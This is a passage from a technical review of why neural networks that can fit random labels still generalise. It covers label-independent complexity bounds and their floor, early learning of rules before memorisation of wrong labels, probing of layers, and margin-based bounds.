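With three or more classes the cancellation is no longer exact, so strictly speaking the complexity of the errors depends on the labels. Suppose there is one training image, and the hypothesis class contains one classifier that always predicts "cat" and one that always predicts "dog". If the image's label is "cat", one classifier is right and one is wrong, and the loss class has a Rademacher complexity of 1/2. If the label is "frog", both are wrong and the complexity is 0.

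This doesn't help with a network that can fit any labelling. Whatever the labels are, its loss class contains every possible pattern of errors on the training images. The complexity is therefore always exactly 1/2 and the bound is above 100 per cent, as with two classes.

Theorists usually replace the loss-class complexity with something simpler anyway. A network for K classes outputs K scores, and the loss is a function of the scores and the label. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, proves that if the loss never changes more than L times as fast as the scores, the complexity of the losses is at most √2 L times the complexity of the scores. For losses that satisfy a related condition, based on the largest change in any one score, Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, give a bound of about √K times the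 complexity of the most complex single score. Both results allow a different loss function for each example. The labels only select these functions, so they do not affect the bound. The 0–1 loss jumps and so fails the condition, but a smoother loss that lies above it can take its place.

VC dimension also has versions for more than two classes. *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014) defines one of them, the graph dimension, using a reference labelling of a set of inputs. For every subset of the inputs, some classifier in the hypothesis class must agree with the reference on that subset and disagree with it on the other inputs in the set. The graph dimension is the size of the largest set for which such a reference labelling exists. The reference can be any labelling, so the graph dimension does not depend on the labels in the training set. *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle*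 (2013) shows that the graph dimension equals the ordinary VC dimension of the functions that record whether each classifier is right or wrong on every possible pair of input and label.

The Natarajan dimension uses two freely chosen reference labellings and is never larger than the graph dimension. According to *Upper bounds on the Natarajan dimensions of some function classes* (2022), the graph dimension for K classes is at most 4.67 log₂ K times the Natarajan dimension, or about 16 times for ten classes. With two classes, both equal the VC dimension.

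### The lowest possible value of a label-independent term

A general argument covers all of these measures, as well as any that nobody has invented yet. Suppose a learning algorithm fits random labels perfectly, and that a bound of the form "test error is at most training error plus a complexity term" holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution. Now draw each label uniformly from the K classes, independently of the input. Every classifier is wrong on a new example with probability 1 − 1/K, and the training error is zero, so the bound can hold only if

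$$\text{complexity term} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{K}$$

A label-independent term can vary with the training inputs but not with their labels, so the inequality holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of input draws, whatever the labels. When the same images have their correct labels, the bound is still at least 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing.

On CIFAR-10 this floor is 0.90, while Inception's gap with true labels is about 0.14. The network gets about 14 per cent of new images wrong, but a label-independent bound can't guarantee an error below 90 per cent. The same limit applies at intermediate corruption levels, because the complexity term is at least 0.90 at every level.

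If the algorithm fits random labels with training error t, the floor is 1 − 1/K − t. On ImageNet, Inception fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels, so the floor is 0.999 − 0.048, or about 0.95. With true labels, the same network had a test error of about 40 per cent.

Assuming that every image has one correct label does not avoid the floor. Some bounds make this assumption, including a version of the VC bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis give for classifiers with no training errors. If someone assigns a random label to every possible image in advance, each image has a fixed label, but the training set still gives no information about the labels of new images. If the set of possible images is large enough, nearly all test images are new, so the error is again close to 1 − 1/K.

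*Same Model, Same Optimizer* (Gonon, 2026) illustrates the argument with inputs on a line. The training set has 32 points drawn at random between −1 and 1, and the correct label of each point is its sign. Gonon replaces a share p of the labels with coin tosses, from p = 0 to p = 1 in steps of 0.1, and trains a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLUs until it makes no training errors. The test labels are corrupted in the same way.

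The correct labels change only once along the line, at zero. With random labels, neighbouring points have different labels half the time, so the network's prediction has to change 15 or 16 times on average. A linear classifier can't do this, because its score is a straight-line function of x and changes sign at most once. A ReLU unit lets the slope change at one point, so 1,024 of them are more than enough.

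Gonon estimates the gap at about p/2. This is the Bayes error, and a classifier that fits the wrong labels usually has a higher error, as the nearest-neighbour rule does. The lower bound on a label-independent term does not depend on this estimate, because at p = 1 every classifier has an error of one half. Any such term must therefore be at least one half at p = 0 too, where the network only has to tell negative numbers from positive ones.

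VC dimension gives a much larger value than this minimum. The construction in the previous section shows that a network with 1,024 ReLUs can fit any labelling of 1,024 points, so its VC dimension is at least 1,024. With 32 training points, the square root of VC dimension over sample size is at least about 5.7, which is too large to be a useful bound on an error rate, since an error rate cannot exceed 1.

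### Why each measure is label-independent

VC dimension and the number of weights, a cruder measure, both depend only on the model class, but they can differ greatly. As Zhao notes, the classifiers that output the sign of sin(ax) have a single parameter a but an infinite VC dimension. For networks whose units output only signs, Zhao gives an upper limit on VC dimension that grows slightly faster than the number of weights. The resulting bound is informative only when there are at least about as many examples as weights, and the small Inception network has about 33 weights for every training image.

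Rademacher complexity does depend on the inputs. If many training images are nearly identical, for example, a class of smooth functions cannot easily give them different labels, which lowers the complexity. Rademacher complexity is hard to compute because each draw of random signs requires finding the classifier in the class that fits them best. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an empirical substitute based on extra output heads that predict random labels.

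Other measures describe the geometry of the inputs more directly. For linear classifiers with a weight vector of length at most B and inputs of length at most r, the Rademacher complexity of the scores is at most Br/√n. The best weight vector for a given set of signs points along the sum of the σᵢxᵢ, and the average length of this sum over random signs is at most r√n, whatever the labels are. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) relates Rademacher complexity to Gaussian width, which measures the size of a set using Gaussian random numbers instead of random signs. Two-class labels cancel here too, because a Gaussian number with mean zero has the same distribution after multiplication by −1. Any other description of the images, such as how tightly they cluster, also stays the same when only the labels change.

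Uniform stability is label-independent because it covers all possible training sets at once. Write A(S) for the classifier that algorithm A returns from training set S, and ℓ for the loss. Then the measure is

$$\beta = \sup_{S,\,S',\,(x,y)} \left|\ell(A(S),(x,y)) - \ell(A(S'),(x,y))\right|$$

where S and S′ differ in one example. For an algorithm that always fits its training labels, β is easy to work out. Take a training set in which some image has the label "cat", and change that one label to "dog". The network answers "cat" for the image before the change and "dog" after it, so its 0–1 loss on the pair (image, "cat") goes from 0 to 1. Hence β = 1, the worst possible value.

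An earlier stability bound for SGD grows with the number of training steps, and Zhang and colleagues call it pessimistic because it allows only a few passes over the data. Their own networks are not uniformly stable over many passes. Weaker kinds of stability depend on the data, but Zhang and colleagues add that the weakest is equivalent to bounding the gap between training and test error and has proved difficult to use.

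Some stability measures are based on the weights instead of the loss. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) describes a version that limits how far the trained weights can move when one example changes. This limit has to hold for all training sets, so it doesn't depend on the labels either.

Sample compression applies to algorithms whose output depends on only k of the n training examples. For a classifier with no training errors, Valle-Pérez and Louis give a bound of 8k ln(n/δ)/n on the test error. This bound does not depend on the labels if the same k holds for every training set. If the algorithm can fit every two-class labelling, the C(n, k) ways to choose k examples and the 2ᵏ ways to label them must together produce all 2ⁿ labellings of the training inputs. This requires k to be at least about 0.23n. With 10,000 examples and δ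 = 0.05, the bound is then above 20, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

k can be much smaller if the theorem restricts the labels. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite a result for two-layer networks trained by SGD on linearly separable classes. SGD then makes only a limited number of weight updates, which limits k. Random labels on a large training set are almost never linearly separable, so the floor does not apply to this bound.

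### Valle-Pérez and Louis's data-complexity criterion

Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven things that a good theory of generalisation should do. One is that, for a fixed network and number of examples, the error it predicts should rise and fall with the true error as the data set changes. The predicted error should be higher for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, and higher again when the labels are corrupted.

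They classify bounds by their assumptions about the distribution and the algorithm, and by whether the complexity term depends on the training set. Bounds without assumptions about the algorithm can be uniform, with one complexity value for the whole class, or non-uniform, with a different value for each classifier. A non-uniform bound can depend on the labels even when each classifier's value is fixed in advance, because the labels influence which classifier the algorithm returns.

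| Bound based on | Complexity term depends on | Rises with label corruption? |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | Model class | No |
| Rademacher complexity | Model class and inputs | No |
| Uniform stability or sample compression | Algorithm | No |
| Margins and weight norms | Trained network and training set | Yes |
| A kernel approximation to a very wide network | Inputs and labels | Yes |
| Sensitivity to changes in the weights | Trained network and training set | Yes |
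| Data-dependent stability | Algorithm and training set | Yes |

The three negative verdicts follow from the definitions. The positive verdicts are based on experiments published by 2020, often only one or two for each kind of bound, and mean only that the term changes in the same direction as test error as label noise increases.

Rademacher complexity could in principle satisfy half of the criterion by differing between MNIST and CIFAR-10, because their images differ. It fails the other half because it ignores the labels, so corrupting them doesn't change it. A better proof of the same kind of bound wouldn't help much. Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that the VC bound is already the best possible, up to a constant factor, among uniform bounds that don't depend on the data. The Rademacher bound also has a matching lower bound, up to a constant and a term that shrinks like 1/√n.

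*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) proposes a more specific, two-part test. A useful measure should be substantially lower for a network trained on true labels than for one trained on random labels. With random labels, it should also grow almost in proportion to the number of examples, since the network must fit each new label separately. A measure that ignores the labels fails the first part because it has the same value for both networks.

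*Generalization bounds via distillation* (2021) calls such comparisons a standard sanity check and adds that Rademacher bounds sharply reflect the presence of random labels. The proof of these bounds uses Rademacher complexity, but the bounds also depend on the labels through the margins of a trained network. They are therefore consistent with the cancellation above, which applies to the complexity itself.

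### Where the argument does not apply

The floor depends on the algorithm being able to fit random labels. If it can't, training error rises with label corruption, so a bound with a label-independent complexity term can track the corruption very well. For example, with two labels, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the complexity term for the first section's class of a thousand classifiers is 2.3 percentage points. Suppose the best classifier misclassifies 3 per cent of correctly labelled training examples.

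| Labels | Training error | Complexity term | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3% | 2.3 points | 5.3% |
| Flip rate 0.2 | about 21.8% | 2.3 points | about 24.1% |
| Random | at least 47.7% | 2.3 points | at least 50% |

The figure of 21.8 per cent comes from the formula for noisy error. The figure for random labels follows from the bound, because every classifier has a test error of 50 per cent on random labels and so, with 95 per cent probability, none has a training error below 47.7 per cent. The complexity term is the same in every row, yet the bound is always close to the true error. A network that interpolates would have zero training error in all three rows, so the complexity term would have to account for the whole difference in test error between them.

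Zhang and colleagues' AlexNet may be an exception among neural networks, since it failed to converge on random labels when they added a penalty on large weights. The floor for that network and training procedure could be well below 0.90. The penalty doesn't lower the VC dimension of the full AlexNet class, which still contains networks that fit the random labels. A bound could be lower as a result of the penalty only if it used the restriction on the weights or some property of the training procedure. Inception fitted the random labels even with the same kind of penalty, so the penalty does not lower the floor in general.

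The argument also does not cover bounds whose model class can depend on the labels. Gonon notes that a smaller class, chosen using the data, could have a lower complexity. The lecture notes *Rademacher Complexity* mention an established example, local Rademacher averages, which consider only functions close to the best one, and which function is best depends on the labels.

A bound must include a cost for choosing the class in this way. Otherwise one could wait until training ends, define a class that contains only the trained network, and report a Rademacher complexity of zero. Leroux and colleagues survey bounds for the set of weights that a network passes through during training, which varies with the labels. Up to constants, most of these bounds have a complexity term of the form

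$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity of the visited set} + \text{dependence on the data} + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Nobody can compute the second quantity in the numerator, the penalty for the choice, for the optimisers that people use in practice, so the newest bounds in the survey replace it with an assumption about stability. A bound that uses the labels can still be loose, as Bartlett and Long (2020) show in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* for a method that fits noisy data exactly.

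A bound can also depend on the labels when its class is fixed. Suppose someone assigns a probability P(h) to each classifier in a countable class before seeing any data. Valle-Pérez and Louis give the following bound for every classifier h with no training errors:

$$\text{test error} \le \frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

The probabilities P(h), called a prior, do not depend on the labels, but the labels determine which h the algorithm returns. The bound is low if correct labels lead to a classifier with a high prior probability, and high if random labels lead to one with a tiny prior probability. With a uniform prior over a finite class, ln(1/P(h)) is the same for every h, namely the logarithm of the number of classifiers, so the bound again does not depend on the labels.

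## How does a network fit wrong labels and still learn the rule?

Networks usually learn the rule behind the correct labels first and fit the wrong labels later. For part of training, they give the correct answer for many of the mislabelled examples. Fitting the wrong labels mostly changes the later layers, and researchers can still recover much of the rule from inside the trained network. The order can differ if the correct labels have no simple pattern for the network to learn early.

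### Simple patterns come first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared how networks learn from real data and from noise. A network that only stored each example separately would learn both in the same way. The researchers trained fully connected networks on MNIST and small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They replaced the labels with random ones in some runs and the images with random noise in others.

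One experiment trained 100 networks for a single pass through the data, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples. With real data, almost all the networks classified many of the examples correctly, and almost none classified many others correctly, so some examples were much easier than others. The examples differed much less in difficulty when the labels or images were random. With random images, the remaining differences were no larger than chance would produce.

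Arpit and colleagues also tracked how complicated the learned function was. They counted the held-out images whose predicted class would change if every pixel changed by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. A high count means many images lie close to a boundary between classes. The count rose during training and was higher for networks trained on noise. When 20 to 80 per cent of the training labels were random, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels. Accuracy then fell while the count rose sharply.

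Dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, affected the two stages differently. With enough dropout, networks fitted far fewer random labels in the available training time, but their accuracy on real data hardly fell. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that regularised networks can still fit random labels, because dropout mainly slows memorisation.

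Arpit and colleagues concluded from these results that the "effective capacity" of a training procedure probably cannot explain test error, since the amount of memorisation depends on the data. Effective capacity is the set of all functions that the procedure can reach on some data set. One could try to repair the classical theory by using this set in place of the model class. The set is smaller than the model class, but it still does not depend on the labels, because it covers every possible labelling at once.

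In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) give a more detailed timeline for a fully connected network on MNIST. They replaced a share η of the labels with random incorrect ones and trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data). The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Flip rate η | Best clean test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when half the wrong labels fit | Final clean test accuracy |
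|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.3% | 5.6 | 18.2 | 85.5% |
| 0.4 | 96.5% | 4.9 | 20.1 | 65.9% |
| 0.6 | 94.8% | 4.1 | 20.9 | 43.0% |
| 0.8 | 86.3% | 3.1 | 23.2 | 20.0% |

After five epochs at η = 0.2, the network gave the correct digit for 96.3 per cent of the mislabelled training images, and the wrong label they had been assigned for at most 3 per cent. Even at η = 0.8, it gave the correct digit for 82.8 per cent of them. Stopping training at the right time would therefore avoid most of the damage. The best epochs in the table were chosen using clean test labels, which people with noisy data often lack. If the corruption is uniform, they can use held-out noisy labels instead, because noisy and clean error then rise and fall together.

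### Why correct labels pull in the same direction

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, explain the usual order by looking at the first steps of gradient descent. The last layer of a network computes a score for each class from a set of features, which are the outputs of the layer before it. Write φⱼ(x) for the strength of feature j on input x, φ̄ⱼ for its average over the training set, and P(c | x) for the probability that the network assigns to class c. In their analysis, a training step changes the weight from feature j to class c in proportion to

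$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\mathbf{1}[y_i=c]-P(c\mid x_i)\bigr)\bigl(\phi_j(x_i)-\bar\phi_j\bigr)$$

At the start of training, the network gives every class about the same probability on every input. The part of the sum that contains P(c | x) then cancels because the differences from the average feature strength add up to zero, leaving only the part with the labels.

Suppose CIFAR-10 had a feature with strength 1 on every cat and 0 on everything else. Its average is 0.1, since a tenth of the 50,000 images are cats. Subtracting that average leaves 0.9 for each cat and −0.1 for every other image. With correct labels, the 5,000 images labelled "cat" therefore add up to 4,500. If all the labels are random, about 500 of the images labelled "cat" are cats and 4,500 are not, so the total is 500 × 0.9 − 4,500 × 0.1 = 0 on average, and it typically differs from 0 by only about 21.

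At a corruption level of p = 0.8, 1,000 cat images keep their original label and contribute 900. The images with redrawn labels add or subtract about 19. The first step therefore moves the weight almost entirely towards the rule, even though 72 per cent of the labels are wrong. Features in an untrained network separate the classes much less cleanly than this one, but any feature that is even slightly more common in one class has the same effect.

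As the network fits the correct labels, P(c | x) approaches 1 for those examples and their contributions shrink, so the wrongly labelled examples make up a growing part of the sum. Stephenson and colleagues measured this in VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They randomised half the labels. At first, the label-dependent part of the gradient was much larger for the correctly labelled images than for the wrongly labelled ones. Late in training, both groups contributed about equally to the full gradient.

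The cancellation happens only if the wrong labels are unrelated to the inputs. Lim and colleagues found that human labelling mistakes often affect whole groups of similar images. Because the images in such a group share features, a network should learn their wrong labels early too, and stopping training early would then help less.

In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise...*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2020) prove that after a limited number of gradient descent steps, a network can give the true label for every training input, including the mislabelled ones. To fit the wrong labels, its weights must move much further from their starting values. They assume that the inputs form tight clusters of similar size, that all inputs in a cluster have the same true label, and that at most a small constant fraction of the labels in each cluster are wrong. The network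 has one hidden layer, wide enough for the number of clusters. Gradient descent trains this layer on squared error from random starting weights, while the output weights stay fixed.

If all inputs in a cluster are identical, the network must give them the same output, and squared error is lowest when that output is the average label. With labels +1 and −1 and a flip rate of 0.2, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in a cluster whose true label is +1, so the output has the correct sign. If the inputs differ slightly, the network can fit a wrong label only by changing its output from +1 to −1 over a very short distance, which takes a large change in the weights. Real photographs don't form such tight clusters, so the theorem can't be used to decide when to stop training a practical network.

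### Where the wrong labels end up

Stephenson and colleagues measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the classes using the outputs of each layer of their networks. They did this twice for the mislabelled training images, grouping them first by true class and then by training label. At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the deeper layers separated the images by true class and showed almost no sign of the wrong labels. By the end of training, the early layers had hardly changed, but the last few layers separated the images by their wrong labels and mixed up the true classes.

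They then tested whether the late layers caused the lost accuracy. They took a network trained for 1,000 epochs and reset the weights of one layer to their values at an earlier epoch. Resetting the last convolutional layer restored more than 90 per cent of the accuracy of the best early-stopped network, although the three fully connected layers after it kept their final weights. Resetting an early layer produced no similar improvement.

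Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, recovered much of the lost accuracy without changing the network's weights. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the outputs of a single layer. Using the same corrupted labels as the network, the probe finds the main directions in which the layer's outputs vary for each class. It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions best fit the image's output.

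With 80 per cent corruption (p = 0.8), a fully connected network on MNIST had a clean test accuracy of 34 per cent, while the probe reached over 80 per cent on the later layers. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, a convolutional network reached 25 per cent and the probe about 75 per cent. At corruption levels from 20 to 80 per cent, the best layer's probe beat the network on every data set and for every network tested, except for one network at 20 per cent.

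The probe can succeed because the correct label is still the most common one in each class. With ten classes and p = 0.8, 28 per cent of the images in each class have the correct label and about 8 per cent have each wrong one. A probe that summarises a whole class in a few directions cannot fit each wrong label separately, so the wrong labels largely average out. Ketha and Ramaswamy picked the best layer by its test accuracy, which slightly inflates the results. Several standard probes did about as well as theirs, so the effect does not depend on one method.

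Ketha and Ramaswamy also tested networks trained on fully random labels, but gave the probe the true training labels. On MNIST the probe reached 95 per cent test accuracy. This is weaker evidence about what the network learned, because the information about the classes came from the probe's labels. The result does show that training on random labels had not erased the visible differences between digits.

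### What networks learn from random labels

Random labels contain no rule, but a network trained on them still learns something about the inputs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) proved that the weights in the first layer align with the principal components of the data, the perpendicular directions that describe how the inputs vary, starting with the direction of greatest variation. The proof assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and centred on zero, and that the starting weights favour no direction.

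The argument relies on symmetry, which is easy to see when the inputs have two coordinates that vary independently by different amounts. Flipping the sign of every input's first coordinate leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. The random labels have no connection to the inputs, and the starting weights are as likely as their flipped versions. Training must therefore produce weights (w₁, w₂) as often as (−w₁, w₂). The average of w₁w₂ then equals its own negative, so it is zero, and the weights vary along the same two axes as the data. Maennel and colleagues also found that the weights aligned closely with the data in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with both random and real labels.

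This alignment can speed up later training. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG-16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. In some settings, the network learned the second set faster than a network trained from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. The researchers rescaled the weights between the two stages to rule out larger weights as the cause.

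Setting each layer's starting weights from the principal components of that layer's inputs produced the same benefit without any labels. In a network with three convolutional layers, test accuracy after 100 training steps on real labels was 40 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for ordinary starting weights. After 1,000 steps the difference had shrunk to 56 against 53 per cent.

In other settings, training on random labels made later training slower. Many units in the late layers became so specialised that they stopped responding to new images, which left the network with less usable capacity. The problem was smaller in wider networks. In the VGG-16 example, final test accuracy on real labels was lower after training on random labels, even when the later training was faster.

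The method used to generate "random" labels also affects test accuracy. Baygorrea and Gomes compared two ways of corrupting every MNIST label. Test accuracy was 10.1 per cent, which is chance level, when they drew each label from all ten classes, but only 0.5 per cent when they drew it from the nine incorrect classes. Labels of the second kind contain information, because each one rules out a class, and the network learned to avoid the correct digit. An experiment that needs uninformative labels must therefore allow some of them to be correct by chance.

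### Addition with wrong answers

Rules and memorisation are easier to tell apart in arithmetic than in photographs, because a wrong sum follows no rule. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add four-digit numbers. Of the 40,000 training sums, 5 per cent had a random answer in which every digit was wrong.

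The transformer first learned to add. By step 4,000 it gave the correct first digit for almost all the corrupted training sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000 this proportion fell as the transformer began to memorise the wrong answers. By the end of training it was almost always right on new sums and reproduced nearly all the wrong answers on the corrupted ones.

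Even then, the network computed correct answers before its final layer. Du and colleagues read a provisional answer from each of the network's four layers. On the corrupted sums, the reading from the second-to-last layer gave the correct first digit about half the time and the wrong digit it had been trained to give about 10 per cent of the time. In the final layer, the figures were about 0 and 100 per cent.

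In a second task, the network answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require it to identify the mentor first. Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the network's internal state. This also made the network worse at recalling memorised wrong answers, even though it could in principle have recalled them without identifying the mentor. Memorisation therefore seems to rely on the same intermediate steps as the rule.

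Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible sums, and up to 80 per cent of the answers were wrong. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers faster than the correct ones, and the difference was larger when fewer answers were wrong. Accuracy on new sums improved well after the networks had fitted the whole training set.

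The two results probably do not conflict, because the tasks differ in what a network can pick up early. In ordinary addition, the first digits of the two numbers are a good guide to the first digit of the answer, so many correct sums share a useful feature from the start, as in the cat example. In modular addition, two correct sums that share a number never have the same answer, so neither number alone makes any answer more likely. The network must combine both numbers before the correct answers reinforce each other.

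Liu and Lu point to their training method, in which each update used the whole training set. They found that the first updates reduced the loss per example more for the wrong answers, which were the smaller group, than for the correct ones. They expect this effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, because each update then uses different wrong answers.

The paper also reports the effect on MNIST, but those results look like chance. After one epoch with 5 per cent wrong labels, the network matched 10.87 per cent of the wrong labels and only 2.86 per cent of the correct ones. A network that misclassifies 97.14 per cent of images and picks among the nine wrong digits at random would match 97.14/9 = 10.8 per cent of the wrong labels without memorising any. One epoch later, the network matched 46.29 per cent of the correct labels and 6.47 per cent of the wrong ones. The evidence for early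 memorisation therefore comes from modular arithmetic, where the probability of matching a wrong label by chance is below 1 per cent.

Liu and Lu's second finding, made at a much higher noise level, agrees with that of Du and colleagues. A known solution to modular addition represents each number as an angle, with 113 steps in a full circle. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and multiples of 113 make no difference because they are full turns. In a network that uses this method, each unit's weights rise and fall like a wave as the number increases from 0 to 112.

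Liu and Lu deleted all but the strongest wave in each unit of their trained networks. When 80 per cent of the training answers were wrong, the filtered network was almost perfect on new sums, although the full network did badly. The deleted part mainly reproduced the wrong answers. In a transformer trained on the same kind of task, a similar filter raised accuracy on new sums from 76.8 to 87.8 per cent and cut the share of memorised wrong answers from 100 to 36.8 per cent.

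The filter works only because the researchers knew what the solution looked like. When they instead kept the units that ranked highest on a general measure of importance, accuracy improved much less. Many of the same units encode both the rule and the wrong answers, so removing units cannot fully separate the two.

### Wrong labels in language-model fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a specific task, so the model already has useful features before it sees any wrong label. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests three older language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. In one task, the models classified reviews as positive or negative, and each wrong label was the opposite of the correct one. The table gives accuracy on clean test labels.

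| Model | Correct labels | η = 0.2 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion weights) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion weights) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With 20 per cent wrong labels the models lost less than 4 points, but with 40 per cent Qwen2 was less accurate than its training labels, 60 per cent of which were correct. Llama-2 did better with 30 per cent wrong labels than with none, so small differences in the table probably mean little. Llama-2's question-answering scores were also irregular, falling from 85.7 with correct answers to 52.2 with 30 per cent wrong ones, but reaching 73.9 with 40 per cent.

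Noise harmed English-to-French translation less in the two larger models. Replacing 40 per cent of the reference translations with unrelated sentences lowered Llama-2's score from 52.0 to 50.4 and Qwen2's from 44.8 to 42.7. This may be because unrelated sentences have little in common, while a flipped review label always supports the only other label. In the calculation for the first training step, flipping 40 per cent of two-class labels leaves 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the original pull towards the rule, while replacing 40 per cent with unrelated labels leaves 0.6.

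The study also compared the internal states of models fine-tuned on clean and noisy data. The early layers were usually very similar and the later layers differed more, as Stephenson and colleagues found in image networks.

### Measuring memorisation as information

The simplest measure of memorisation is the share of wrong training labels that the network reproduces. As the MNIST example showed, this share can be well above zero by chance. Another measure is how much information the network contains about the wrong labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2020) looked for this information in the weights, while Baygorrea and Gomes looked in the predictions, where it is much easier to compute.

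Let Y be the true class of a training example, Ỹ its training label and Ŷ the network's prediction. The entropy H(Ỹ | Y) is the uncertainty about the training label for someone who knows the true class. The mutual information I(Ŷ; Ỹ | Y) is the amount by which the prediction reduces that uncertainty. Baygorrea and Gomes divide the second by the first:

$$\text{memorisation information} = \frac{I(\hat Y;\tilde Y\mid Y)}{H(\tilde Y\mid Y)}$$

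The result is 1 if the network reproduces every training label. It is 0, apart from sampling error, if the predictions do not depend on which examples got which wrong labels. The result reached 0.86 to 0.94 on the MNIST training set by epoch 200, for flip rates from 0.2 to 1. It was at most 0.031 on test images with newly drawn wrong labels, which the network could not have memorised.

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a lower bound on this quantity. Let e be the share of training labels that the prediction gets wrong, and K the number of classes. Someone who knows the prediction can recover the training label in two steps. They first need to know whether the prediction matches it, which takes at most h(e) = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e) units of information on average. If it does not match, they need to know which of the K − 1 other labels is right, which takes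 at most ln(K − 1) more. The remaining uncertainty is no larger than the average total, so for e up to 1 − 1/K

$$\text{memorisation information} \ge 1-\frac{h(e)+e\ln(K-1)}{H(\tilde Y\mid Y)}$$

With ten classes and η = 0.2, the uncertainty H(Ỹ | Y) is 0.94. A network that predicts the correct class for every training image disagrees with a fifth of the labels, so e = 0.2. The numerator is then also 0.94 and the bound is zero, which is correct for a network that has memorised nothing. The network in the experiment ended with a training error of 0.8 per cent, which gives a bound of 0.93. The measured value, using the network's top prediction for each image, was about 0.95.

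The share of wrong labels that a network reproduces gives no corresponding upper bound on its memorisation information. A network could answer correctly on correctly labelled images but replace each wrong label with a different wrong label according to a fixed code. It would reproduce none of the wrong labels, but its memorisation information would be 1, because anyone who knew the code and the true class could work out every wrong label from its predictions.

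The measured values were so close to the Fano bound that training accuracy largely determined them. The main advantage of the information measure is that labels matched by chance do not raise it. After one epoch with fully random labels, the network matched 10.5 per cent of the wrong labels, but its memorisation information was only 0.002.

Memorisation information changes with the labels, but it can't explain why models that interpolate differ in test error. These models all reproduce every training label, so their memorisation information is always 1. For example, the nearest-neighbour classifier and Belkin's simplex classifier both have a value of 1, but their clean errors differ greatly in high dimensions.

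## Do margins, weight norms and flatness tell clean labels from corrupted ones?

Networks that fit every training label can still differ in their margins (how confident their scores are), their weight norms (how large their weights are) and their flatness (how little their predictions change when the weights change slightly). All three depend on the labels. Under ordinary training, random labels usually lead to smaller margins, larger norms and less flatness than true labels do. However, a different learning rate or training target can reverse this order, so none of the three reliably explains test error.

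A bound can use such a property even if the full model class can fit any labels. For each number c, the networks whose weight norm is at most c form a class. The bound for a trained network uses the complexity of the smallest of these classes that contains it, plus a small term for choosing c after training. If fitting random labels requires large weights, the classes with a small c cannot fit them, so the floor of 1 − 1/K from the argument about label-independent measures doesn't apply to those classes.

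### Margins and their scale

Suppose a network gives an image a score of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "frog". If the training label is "cat", the margin is 5 − 3 = 2. If the label is "frog", the margin is 1 − 5 = −4. A positive margin means the network fits the label, so an interpolating network has only positive margins.

A margin's size means little by itself, because multiplying the last layer's weights by ten raises a margin of 2 to 20 without changing any prediction. Training also increases margins after the network has fitted every label. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, approaches zero only as the scores grow without limit, so the weights and margins keep growing. As *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* points out, the weight norm then mostly reflects how long training went on. A useful measure therefore has to compare the margins with the size of the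 weights.

### The spectrally normalised margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove a bound that makes this comparison. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

$$\text{test error} \le \text{share of training margins} \le \gamma \;+\; \tilde O\left(\frac{\|X\|\,R_A}{\gamma n}\ln W + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

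The first term on the right is the share of training examples whose margin is at most γ. A larger γ shrinks the complexity term but can increase this share. The symbol Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared input lengths, and W is the width of the widest layer, counting the input as a layer. If every input has length B, then ‖X‖ = B√n, and the complexity term falls like 1/√n as long as R_A/γ stays fixed.

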